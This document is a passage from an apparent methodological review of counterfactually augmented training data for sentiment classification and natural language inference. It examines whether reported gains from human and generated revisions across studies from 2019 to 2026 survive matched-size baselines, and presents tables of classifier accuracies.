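|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | SVM | 73.2 | 74.5 | 79.3 | 62.9 to 74.3 |
| Amazon | BERT | 76.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 61.8 to 78.4 |
| Twitter | SVM | 62.5 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 57.6 to 62.8 |
| Twitter | BERT | 76.4 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 62.7 to 79.3 |
| Yelp | SVM | 79.9 | 81.9 | 85.6 | 67.8 to 81.3 |
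| Yelp | BERT | 83.7 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 77.1 to 84.7 |

The first three columns of scores give the additive and matched-size comparisons. The third comparison, between human and machine revisions, tests whether the editor has to be human. It is the only one of the three that keeps both the total number of training examples and the source reviews the same.

All four classifiers in the study scored higher on all three corpora when trained with human revisions than with ordinary reviews. The lead ranged from 1.7 points, for a Bi-LSTM on Yelp, to 10.2, for BERT on Twitter. BERT's Twitter lead looks inflated, because its score there fell from 76.4 after training on the seeds to 72.6 after training on twice as many ordinary reviews, which suggests an unlucky training run. BERT's leads of 3.3 points on Amazon and 2.3 on Yelp are more reliable estimates of the gain.

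### Human and automatic revision

The four programs perform *style transfer*, rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its content. Here their task was to reverse the sentiment of reviews. They processed one sentence at a time and truncated long ones, and the researchers then joined the results into reviews.

The SVM was 5.0 to 16.4 points more accurate on Amazon with human revisions than with machine revisions, and 4.3 to 17.8 points more accurate on Yelp. Kaushik and colleagues take this as a hint that human feedback is valuable. But the programs often failed to change the opinion a review expressed. When BERT trained only on the output of one program, it classified 37.9 per cent of ordinary reviews correctly, well below the 50 per cent it would get by guessing. That is what would happen if most of the rewritten reviews still expressed their original opinion under the opposite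 label. When BERT trained only on human revisions, it classified 80.4 per cent correctly. The experiment shows that training on correct revisions works better than training on badly labelled ones, but it cannot show how a more capable program would do.

The paper also claims that adding machine revisions often works better than using the same total number of ordinary reviews, but its results show this in only 8 of 48 comparisons. Six of the eight are on Twitter, where the scores with ordinary reviews were unusually low, and in the other two the difference is less than half a point.

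### Replacing words with noise

The follow-up also tested the assumption behind the method, that the words editors change are the ones whose meaning carries over to other text. The idea comes from a linear model. A hidden factor *z* influences both a relevant feature *x*₁ and a spurious feature *x*₂, but the label depends only on *x*₁:

*x*₁ = *bz* + noise, *x*₂ = *cz* + noise, *y* = *ax*₁ + noise

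If *x*₁ is measured exactly, least squares gives it the weight *a* and gives *x*₂ zero. Now suppose *x*₁ is measured with error of variance *v*. If *b*, *c* and all the other variances equal 1, the weights become 3*a*/(3 + 2*v*) for *x*₁ and *av*/(3 + 2*v*) for *x*₂, which are equal at *v* = 3. As the error in the relevant feature *x*₁ grows, the classifier relies more on the spurious feature *x*₂, which still carries some information about *z*. Conversely, when *x*₁ has some error, adding noise to *x*₂ shifts weight back towards *x*₁.

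To imitate this in text, Kaushik and colleagues used random words to replace either the words that editors had changed in the 1.7k original reviews or all the other words. They then trained classifiers on the altered reviews. The results below are for complete replacement, in per cent.

| Test text | SVM, no noise | SVM, edited words replaced | SVM, other words replaced | BERT, no noise | BERT, edited words replaced | BERT, other words replaced |
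|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Revised IMDb | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |
| Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

On IMDb, the SVM lost about as much accuracy without the edited words as without the others. On Yelp, it fell almost to chance without the edited words but gained 1.5 points without the others, even though the others make up most of a review. So the text that editors left alone helps this classifier with film reviews but not elsewhere. Its 17.1 per cent accuracy on revised reviews supports this, because without the edited words it had to rely on cues such as genre, which go with the opposite verdict in a revised review.

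The IMDb figure of 87.8 is doubtful because an appendix gives 80.0 for what appears to be the same SVM on the same test. If 80.0 is correct, replacing the edited words would lower accuracy on IMDb by only about 3 points, which would make the contrast with Yelp larger.

BERT fits the prediction less well. It lost 13.6 points on Yelp when noise replaced all the other words, probably because random words destroy the kind of sentences it was trained on. It improved slightly, to about 85 on Yelp and 79 on Amazon, when noise replaced only 10 to 30 per cent of those words.

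The researchers repeated the experiment with words chosen by a neural network's attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. The SVM scored 75.9 on Yelp when those words were replaced and 74.4 when all the others were replaced. The human choice of words therefore captured something that attention did not. But none of these training sets contained revised reviews, so the experiment supports the theory of why revision should help but does not measure how much it helps.

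### Replacing half of the reviews with revisions

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, kept the training set at its original size and replaced half the reviews with revisions. They say only that they sampled the revisions at random, so the mixed set could draw on as few as half the number of source reviews in the ordinary set, or as many as the same number. They tested on 2,104 tweets from a different collection than the one used in 2019, and averaged five runs. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

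| Classifier | Test text | Ordinary reviews | Half revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | IMDb | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | Tweets | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BERT | IMDb | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| BERT | Tweets | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Logistic regression, which like the SVM gives each word a weight, gained mostly on negative tweets. The paper reports F1 for positive tweets and the average for the two labels, which implies that F1 for negative tweets rose from about 0.45 to 0.71. BERT gained much less than logistic regression on tweets, and less than it lost on film reviews.

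In the weights learned from ordinary reviews, "horror" was the second most negative word and "romantic" the third most positive. When half of the reviews were revised, neither word was in the top twenty on its side, and opinion words had replaced them. "Not" became the fifth most negative word, probably because editors had inserted it to make positive reviews negative, much as the editors of sentence pairs inserted "no" to make contradictions. Relying on "not" may do little harm in sentiment classification, because Sen and colleagues also found it among the hundred words most informative about the label in the tweets.

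They also varied the share of revisions in the training data for logistic regression. Scores on outside text rose and then fell as the share increased, with the best results from an equal mix of originals and revisions. They suspect that with too many revisions the classifier learns the editors' habits. Reversed cues may also contribute, because "horror" is associated with positive labels in a training set made only of revisions. In Kaushik and colleagues' follow-up, an SVM trained only on revisions scored 58.3 per cent on original reviews and 91.2 per cent on revised ones.

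### RoBERTa and freer rewriting

The sentiment results for RoBERTa are important because its results for inference ranged from no effect to a loss of about four points. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, trained RoBERTa-base on single sentences from the IMDb reviews and their revisions. In their matched-size experiment, every training set had 8,173 sentences. The baseline set had no counterfactual sentences, and each of the other sets had 2,203. They trained each model from 30 random starts.

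They also asked whether edits should be minimal. Their own method extracts the things a sentence mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A language model trained on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence containing them. One version keeps the neutral opening of the original sentence, and the other keeps only its first word. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Counterfactual sentences | Twitter | Amazon | Yelp |
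|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| Human, minimal | 80.3 | 91.9 | 94.5 |
| Automatic, minimal (swaps words for antonyms) | 77.6 | 91.0 | 94.2 |
| Automatic, minimal (removes or replaces words) | 77.0 | 90.0 | 93.2 |
| Automatic, freer (keeps neutral opening) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| Automatic, freer (keeps first word) | 78.9 | 91.8 | 94.9 |

With human revisions, RoBERTa gained 2.4 points on Twitter and 1.5 on Amazon. Both differences are at least five times their standard error across training runs, so random starts do not explain them. The 0.2-point loss on Yelp is about one standard error.

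RoBERTa's gain on Amazon is less than half of BERT's 3.3 points, but RoBERTa had fewer errors to correct. With the revisions, both models made about 16 per cent fewer errors on Amazon. The comparison is rough because the test sets and training texts differ, but it suggests that a smaller gain in points need not mean revision has become less useful.

Adding all the human revisions to all the ordinary sentences gave a training set of 16,679 sentences. Accuracy was then 81.3 on Twitter, 92.0 on Amazon and 93.9 on Yelp. Training on twice as much text, with almost four times as many revisions, raised accuracy by one point on Twitter, barely changed it on Amazon and lowered it slightly on Yelp. Revised reviews may have diminishing returns too, though accuracy here was still above the ordinary baseline on two of the three corpora.

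The freer rewrites did better than the automatic minimal edits and, outside Twitter, about as well as the human ones. This does not show that minimal edits are a mistake, because the methods differed in other ways too. Howard and colleagues checked 50 sentences from each automatic method and judged that the freer methods had produced the intended sentiment in 46 and 40 per cent of them, against 28 and 24 per cent for the minimal ones. Their language model had also trained on additional film reviews, so its sentences could introduce vocabulary that an edit would not.

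Howard and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the method the same. Choosing the rewrites most similar to each original sentence, instead of the least similar, raised accuracy from 77.0 to 77.7 on Twitter and from 91.5 to 92.0 on Amazon, and barely changed it on Yelp. Staying close to the original seems to help a little, even if the smallest possible change isn't necessary.

### Marking evidence instead of rewriting it

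*Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) compared sentiment and inference using a related method. Annotators highlight the words that support a label, and the model learns from both the highlights and the label. The method adds no text, so the number of examples and source texts stays the same. Like counterfactual revision, it is meant to show a model which words matter.

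The sentiment data were 1,200 film reviews, and the inference data were 6,318 SNLI pairs, all entailments or contradictions. In one training method, the model predicts the label and the highlighted words together. In the other, it first selects the evidence and then classifies from the selected words alone. ELECTRA is a pretrained model released after BERT. Scores are accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, both multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs.

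| Test text | Model | Labels only | Label and evidence together | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | BERT | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| Amazon | ELECTRA | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Twitter | BERT | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 |
| Twitter | ELECTRA | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | BERT | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| Yelp | ELECTRA | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| MNLI (matched genres) | BERT | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
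| MNLI (matched genres) | ELECTRA | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Highlights produced large gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews, though not for every combination of model and method, and mixed results on Twitter. They produced no real gain on MNLI. ELECTRA lost 4.6 points there with one method and 9.4 with the other, so the paper is too generous to that model when it describes inference performance as comparable with and without highlights. The difference between sentiment and inference therefore also appears with highlighting, which neither changes the amount of text nor narrows its sources.

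### Why the two tasks might differ

The obvious explanation is that a few opinion words such as "awful" signal sentiment in different kinds of text, while inference depends on many relations between two sentences. The word "sleeping" can support entailment in one pair and contradiction in another. Katakkar and colleagues found that annotators had highlighted 21 per cent of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but 80 per cent of those in the inference data. They suggest this may be why highlights did not help with inference.

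Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The inference pairs came from the follow-up study by Kaushik and colleagues, who had kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words for their main inference experiment. If the 80 per cent figure was calculated on that sample, the selection would have raised it. Katakkar and colleagues also checked how often a word highlighted in film reviews leaned towards the same label in other corpora. The share was 65 per cent for Yelp but only 48 per cent for Amazon, where chance would give about half, yet highlights helped BERT most on Amazon. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because their count gives a word like "the" as much weight as "awful".

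The noise experiment, which Kaushik and colleagues also ran on SNLI pairs with BERT, is a more direct test. Here they used highlighted words in place of edited ones. In a version with roughly equal numbers of highlighted and other words, accuracy on MNLI fell from 74.1 to 54.6 when noise replaced the highlighted words and to 61.9 when it replaced the others. Even light noise in the other words never raised accuracy on MNLI, whereas it had slightly raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon and Yelp. These results fit the idea that inference uses more of the text, but they do not show that revised pairs failed to help for that reason.

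The choice of model affects the size of the gain. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, logistic regression gained 16 points of F1 on tweets and BERT gained 2. But the choice of model cannot explain the difference between sentiment classification and natural language inference, because BERT gained on all the outside sentiment corpora, while Joshi and He found no clear gain for BERT on MNLI at equal size.

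Editors may also change more of the features that determine the label when they revise a review than when they revise a short sentence. Sen and colleagues found that 98 per cent of revised reviews changed an opinion word, 75 per cent involved a negation and 39 per cent involved a hedge, so most revisions combined several kinds of change. An edit to a short sentence usually changes one thing. If incomplete edits limit the benefit for natural language inference, they should limit it less for reviews. None of these studies tested this by restricting reviews to one kind of edit.

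The tests differ too. Film-genre cues help little with Amazon reviews, whereas MNLI shares many of SNLI's cues, so dropping the cues is more likely to reduce accuracy in inference. Kaushik and colleagues similarly note that a link between genre and verdict in book reviews might fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. Huang and colleagues found little difference on the GLUE diagnostic set, but that is only a weak test of this.

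The study designs also favored sentiment. Sen and colleagues apparently trained on about 1,700 examples, a size at which Joshi and He found a gain for inference as well. Augmentation also reduced the variety of source text more for sentence pairs than for reviews, because each seed pair had four revisions and each review had one. Total size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the RoBERTa result on 8,173 sentences, but only about a quarter of those sentences were revisions.

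## Whether papers from 2022 to 2026 keep the matched-size baseline

Most later papers on counterfactual revision propose a new way to generate the revisions or train on them, and report higher accuracy. If the baseline model was trained on less text, the gain may come from the larger training set rather than from counterfactual revision.

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses language models to write the revisions. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the human revisions of Kaushik and colleagues but changes the training objective, the quantity a model minimises as it learns. Part of this work appeared earlier in a conference paper, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023). *PairCFR* also changes the objective. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,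 2026) generates revisions in seven languages, and *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) revises reviews one opinion at a time.

| Paper and task | Baseline training set | Training set with revisions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, inference | 20,000 SNLI pairs | The same pairs + generated revisions | Additive |
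| Wen and colleagues, sentiment | 8,544 film-review sentences | The same sentences + generated revisions | Additive |
| Howard and colleagues, sentiment | 8,173 sentences | 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them counterfactual | Matched-size |
| Fan and colleagues, inference, main result | 1,666 seeds | 8,330 pairs | Additive |
| Fan and colleagues, inference, extra check | As many ordinary pairs | 8,330 pairs | Matched-size |
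| *PairCFR*, inference | 8,330 ordinary pairs | 8,330 pairs | Matched-size |
| *PairCFR*, sentiment | 3,414 ordinary reviews | 3,414 reviews | Matched-size |
| Wang and colleagues, topic classification | Original training set | The same set + at most one revision per example | Additive |
| Rafiuddin and colleagues, sentiment | Original training set | The same set + revisions that passed automatic checks | Additive |

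Two of these sizes are inferred. *PairCFR* states that every method received the same number of training examples, so its baselines should be as large as the augmented sets. Fan and colleagues do not report the size of their seed set.

### A nine-point gain that fits the null result

Fan and colleagues report average accuracy on the two halves of MNLI. BERT scores 54.3 per cent when trained on a set they call "Seed" and 63.5 per cent when trained on the human-revised data, a gain of 9.2 points. RoBERTa scores 67.9 and 71.0 per cent, a gain of 3.1 points. These gains seem to refute Huang and colleagues.

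They describe the seed set as the part of SNLI that Kaushik and colleagues edited, whose training portion has 1,666 pairs. Their scores fit this size. After training on the seed set, their BERT labelled 71.5 per cent of original SNLI pairs correctly, close to the 72.2 per cent that BERT scored with the seeds in the 2019 experiments. With 8.3k ordinary pairs, BERT scored 77.8 per cent in those experiments. The gains therefore almost certainly come from adding pairs to the seed set, which made the training set five times as large. *PairCFR* supplies the matched-size figures, averaged here over the two halves of MNLI.

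| Source | Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Seeds (1,666) | 54.3 | 67.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | Seeds + revisions (8,330) | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| | *Additive difference* | +9.2 | +3.1 |
| *PairCFR* | Ordinary pairs (8,330) | 58.4 | 70.8 |
| *PairCFR* | Seeds + revisions (8,330) | 59.7 | 70.6 |
| | *Matched-size difference* | +1.3 | −0.2 |

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020, with an improvement over the seeds but none over an equal number of ordinary pairs. In the additive comparison, the augmented set also gets more training than the seeds. Fan and colleagues list ten passes through the data in batches of five, which is about 3,300 updates for the seeds and 16,700 for the augmented set.

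Scores from different papers should not be compared directly, because BERT trained on the same 8,330 pairs scored 63.5 in one paper and 59.7 in the other. That gap is three times as large as the matched-size difference.

Fan and colleagues collected an equally large set of unedited data to control for size. In the conference paper they conclude that augmented data "cannot always outperform the same amount of unaugmented data". In the journal version they write that it generally did, except with a Bi-LSTM on inference. The two statements are compatible, but the second implies that BERT and RoBERTa gained on MNLI at equal size, which neither Huang and colleagues nor Joshi and He found. Both versions of Fan and colleagues' paper show these results only in a graph, without repeated runs, so they are weaker evidence than the studies that report the spread between runs.

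### What the new objective adds

Fan and colleagues also attribute the weak results of revision to incomplete edits, and they derive a condition under which revision should help. Suppose an ideal linear classifier gives the edited relevant features weights with squared length *E*, and the unedited relevant features weights with squared length *U*. A classifier trained on ordinary data uses both sets of features but adds spurious weights with squared length *S*. A classifier trained on augmented data uses only the edited features. Its weights point closer to the ideal direction than the ordinary classifier's when *U*/*E* is smaller than *S*/(*E* + *U*). If *E* = 4 and *U* = 1, the augmented data produces the worse classifier when *S* = 1 and the better one when *S* = 2. Revision should therefore help most where editors change nearly all the relevant features. Fan and colleagues think this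 is more likely for sentiment than for inference.

Their objective adds two penalties meant to bring back the unedited features. One favours features that predict the label equally well in originals and revisions. The other pushes an original and its revision to agree in the part of their representation that does not affect the prediction. On MNLI this raised BERT from 63.5 to 64.7 and RoBERTa from 71.0 to 72.7. The training data were identical, so their size cannot explain the improvement. Of BERT's 10.4-point rise over the seeds, 9.2 points came with the larger dataset and 1.2 with the objective. For RoBERTa, 3.1 points came with the larger dataset and 1.7 with the objective.

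Gains this small are sensitive to changes in the baseline. Between the conference paper and the journal version, BERT's average with ordinary training on sentiment data from outside the training domain fell from 89.0 to 88.4, while its average with the new objective stayed at 90.1. The lower baseline alone raised the reported gain from 1.1 to 1.7 points.

### PairCFR as a repeat of the SNLI test

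*PairCFR* uses ordinary training on the human revisions as one of its baselines, so it contains a new matched-size test of the SNLI data, with seven runs per model. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent. The columns headed "new objective" use the same revised data.

| Test | BERT, ordinary pairs | BERT, revised data | BERT, new objective | RoBERTa, ordinary pairs | RoBERTa, revised data | RoBERTa, new objective |
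|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78.9 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| MNLI | 58.4 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Spelling errors | 53.6 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| Word overlap | 50.8 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Negation | 41.0 | 35.4 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 45.8 | 55.2 |

Huang and colleagues did not report accuracy on SNLI. In these results, RoBERTa lost more than four points on SNLI and almost nothing on MNLI. The revised data therefore reduced accuracy mainly on the corpus whose cues they weaken, which is modest evidence in favour of revision.

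Joshi and He measured a loss of almost four points for RoBERTa on MNLI, where Huang and colleagues saw none. The results in *PairCFR* agree with those of Huang and colleagues, and both of these teams allowed up to 20 passes through the data and tuned the learning rate. The loss Joshi and He measured is now more likely to have come from a short training schedule or a lucky sample of ordinary examples than from the revisions themselves.

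BERT's gain of 1.3 points is about two standard errors, so it may be a small benefit or chance. A third model, a version of Sentence-BERT, started lower, at 54.9 on MNLI, and gained 2.4 points. Among the three models, the stronger ones gained less, as Joshi and He expected.

The augmented models again lose accuracy on the negation set, by 5.5 points for BERT, 6.7 for RoBERTa and 10.2 for Sentence-BERT. All three improve on the word overlap set, which adds a phrase of similar length, so length cannot explain the loss. *PairCFR* averages the out-of-domain tests into one score, so these opposite changes don't show. For BERT, that score is 52.4 with ordinary pairs and 52.7 with revised data.

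The new objective adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Each original also goes into the same training batch as its revisions, so the model has to separate them directly. This raised MNLI accuracy by 1.7 points for BERT and 1.4 for RoBERTa compared with ordinary training on the same revised data.

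RoBERTa gets part of its improvement without revisions. Another baseline applied a contrastive loss to original pairs and their machine paraphrases. With this baseline, RoBERTa scored 71.5 on MNLI, half a point below its score with revisions and the new objective. BERT scored 58.2, over three points below its corresponding score, so combining revisions with contrastive training matters more for BERT.

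Grouping originals with their revisions, without any contrastive loss, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the negation set from 45.8 to 54.4, slightly above the score with ordinary pairs. It changed RoBERTa's other out-of-domain scores by 0.6 points or less. BERT gained less than a point on negation. For RoBERTa, at least, the damage seems to depend on how training presents the pairs as well as on what editors wrote.

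The paper also varies the number of revisions per seed from one to four, using T5, another pretrained model. MNLI accuracy rose from 66.4 to 71.4, which the researchers credit to the diversity of the revisions. But the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so this is another result that adds data instead of holding size fixed. Their comparison with 20,000 ordinary pairs is more informative because the ordinary set is 2.4 times as large as the augmented one. T5 scored 70.6 on MNLI with the ordinary pairs and 71.4 with the 8,300 augmented pairs, using a contrastive loss. That is a good result per example, although the larger lead in the average score comes almost entirely from the word overlap set.

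For sentiment, the matched-size results are less favourable than the 2020 ones. With revised data, BERT did no better on Amazon reviews, gained 1.6 points on Twitter and lost 1.1 on Yelp. RoBERTa gained 1.4 on Amazon and 2.0 on Twitter, close to what Howard and colleagues found, but lost 1.8 on Yelp. With ten runs per model, the Yelp losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Revised film reviews still seem to help on some outside text, but the earlier advantage on all three corpora was not replicated.

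### AutoCAD and the larger model behind it

Wen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on their 20,000 SNLI pairs and used it to find the words that most influenced each prediction. T5 then replaced those words to suit a new label, and the researchers kept a revision only if RoBERTa-large assigned it that label. They added the revisions they kept to the 20,000 pairs. The table gives average accuracy on the two halves of MNLI.

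| Model trained | 20,000 originals | + back-translations | + human revisions | + generated revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.4 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| BERT-large | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 74.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 75.6 | 74.4 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 |

Back-translation rewords a text by translating it into another language and back, without changing the label. It added one version of each original, so the source texts were the same and the number of additions similar. The 2019 study lacked this kind of control. However, machine rewordings may stay too close to the original to teach a model much. The back-translations hardly helped on MNLI, so the generated revisions did more than repeat the same captions.

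The experiment still cannot show that a generated revision helps more than a new ordinary pair, because Wen and colleagues did not try adding any of the half a million further pairs in SNLI. The human and generated revisions also seem to differ in number, since the human training set has only 6,664 revisions, while the program started from 20,000 originals.

BERT may also have learned from RoBERTa-large, which was used to check every label and was about 17 points more accurate than BERT-base on MNLI. BERT-base gained 6.5 points and BERT-large 5.0, but the two RoBERTa models gained only 1.1 and 1.9. A second result also supports this explanation. BERT-base's gain fell to 3.1 points when the training objective specified only that the old label was wrong, and not which new label was right. The rest of the gain depended on the new label, which RoBERTa-large had confirmed.

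For sentiment, rewording accounts for nearly all of the gain on ordinary text. Averaged over IMDb and Yelp, the generated revisions beat the best of three label-preserving methods by half a point for BERT-base and by less than a tenth of a point for the other three models. The generated revisions had a clearer advantage for BERT-base and both RoBERTa models on two sets of test reviews that people had edited to flip the verdict, but training on any revisions is likely to help there. For BERT-large, they beat all three label-preserving methods on one of these sets and lost to one method on the other.

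### Additive baselines in 2026

Wang and colleagues generate revisions mainly to explain a language model's decisions, so each revision is meant to change the model's prediction, which may not be the correct label. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned the language model Gemma3-12B to sort sentences by topic. One training set contained only the original examples. The others added revisions that had reached their target label, which could at most double the size of the set.

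With revisions from the paper's own method, average accuracy rose from 92.5 to 93.1 per cent on one dataset and from 76.9 to 77.2 per cent on a dataset of Bible verses. The paper calls this a consistent improvement, but accuracy on the Bible verses fell in four of the seven languages. Two other ways of generating revisions lowered the average on that dataset. The tests used the original test sentences, so they don't measure accuracy on text from other sources.

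An additive baseline is reasonable where labelled text is scarce, as it might be in Swahili. Swahili accuracy rose from 89.7 to 92.2 on the first dataset and fell from 78.4 to 77.5 on the second.

Rafiuddin and colleagues study reviews that can praise a laptop's battery and criticise its screen. Their revisions reverse the opinion of one feature and leave the others unchanged. Adding these revisions to the original training data raised test accuracy from 87.2 to 88.4 per cent, and accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8 to 74.6 per cent. Again, there was no comparison with training on an equally large set of ordinary reviews, and the larger gain was on edited text.

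Even the comparison between their method and its rivals may not use training sets of equal size. Their automatic checks accepted 68.9 per cent of the candidates from their own method, 52.7 per cent from plain prompting and 41.8 per cent from swapping in words of opposite sentiment. If they started with the same number of candidates for each method and trained on all that passed, their own method supplied about 65 per cent more revisions than word-swapping. Using the same number of accepted revisions from each method would remove that difference. Training on the same number of newly labelled reviews in place of the revisions would provide the missing matched-size baseline.
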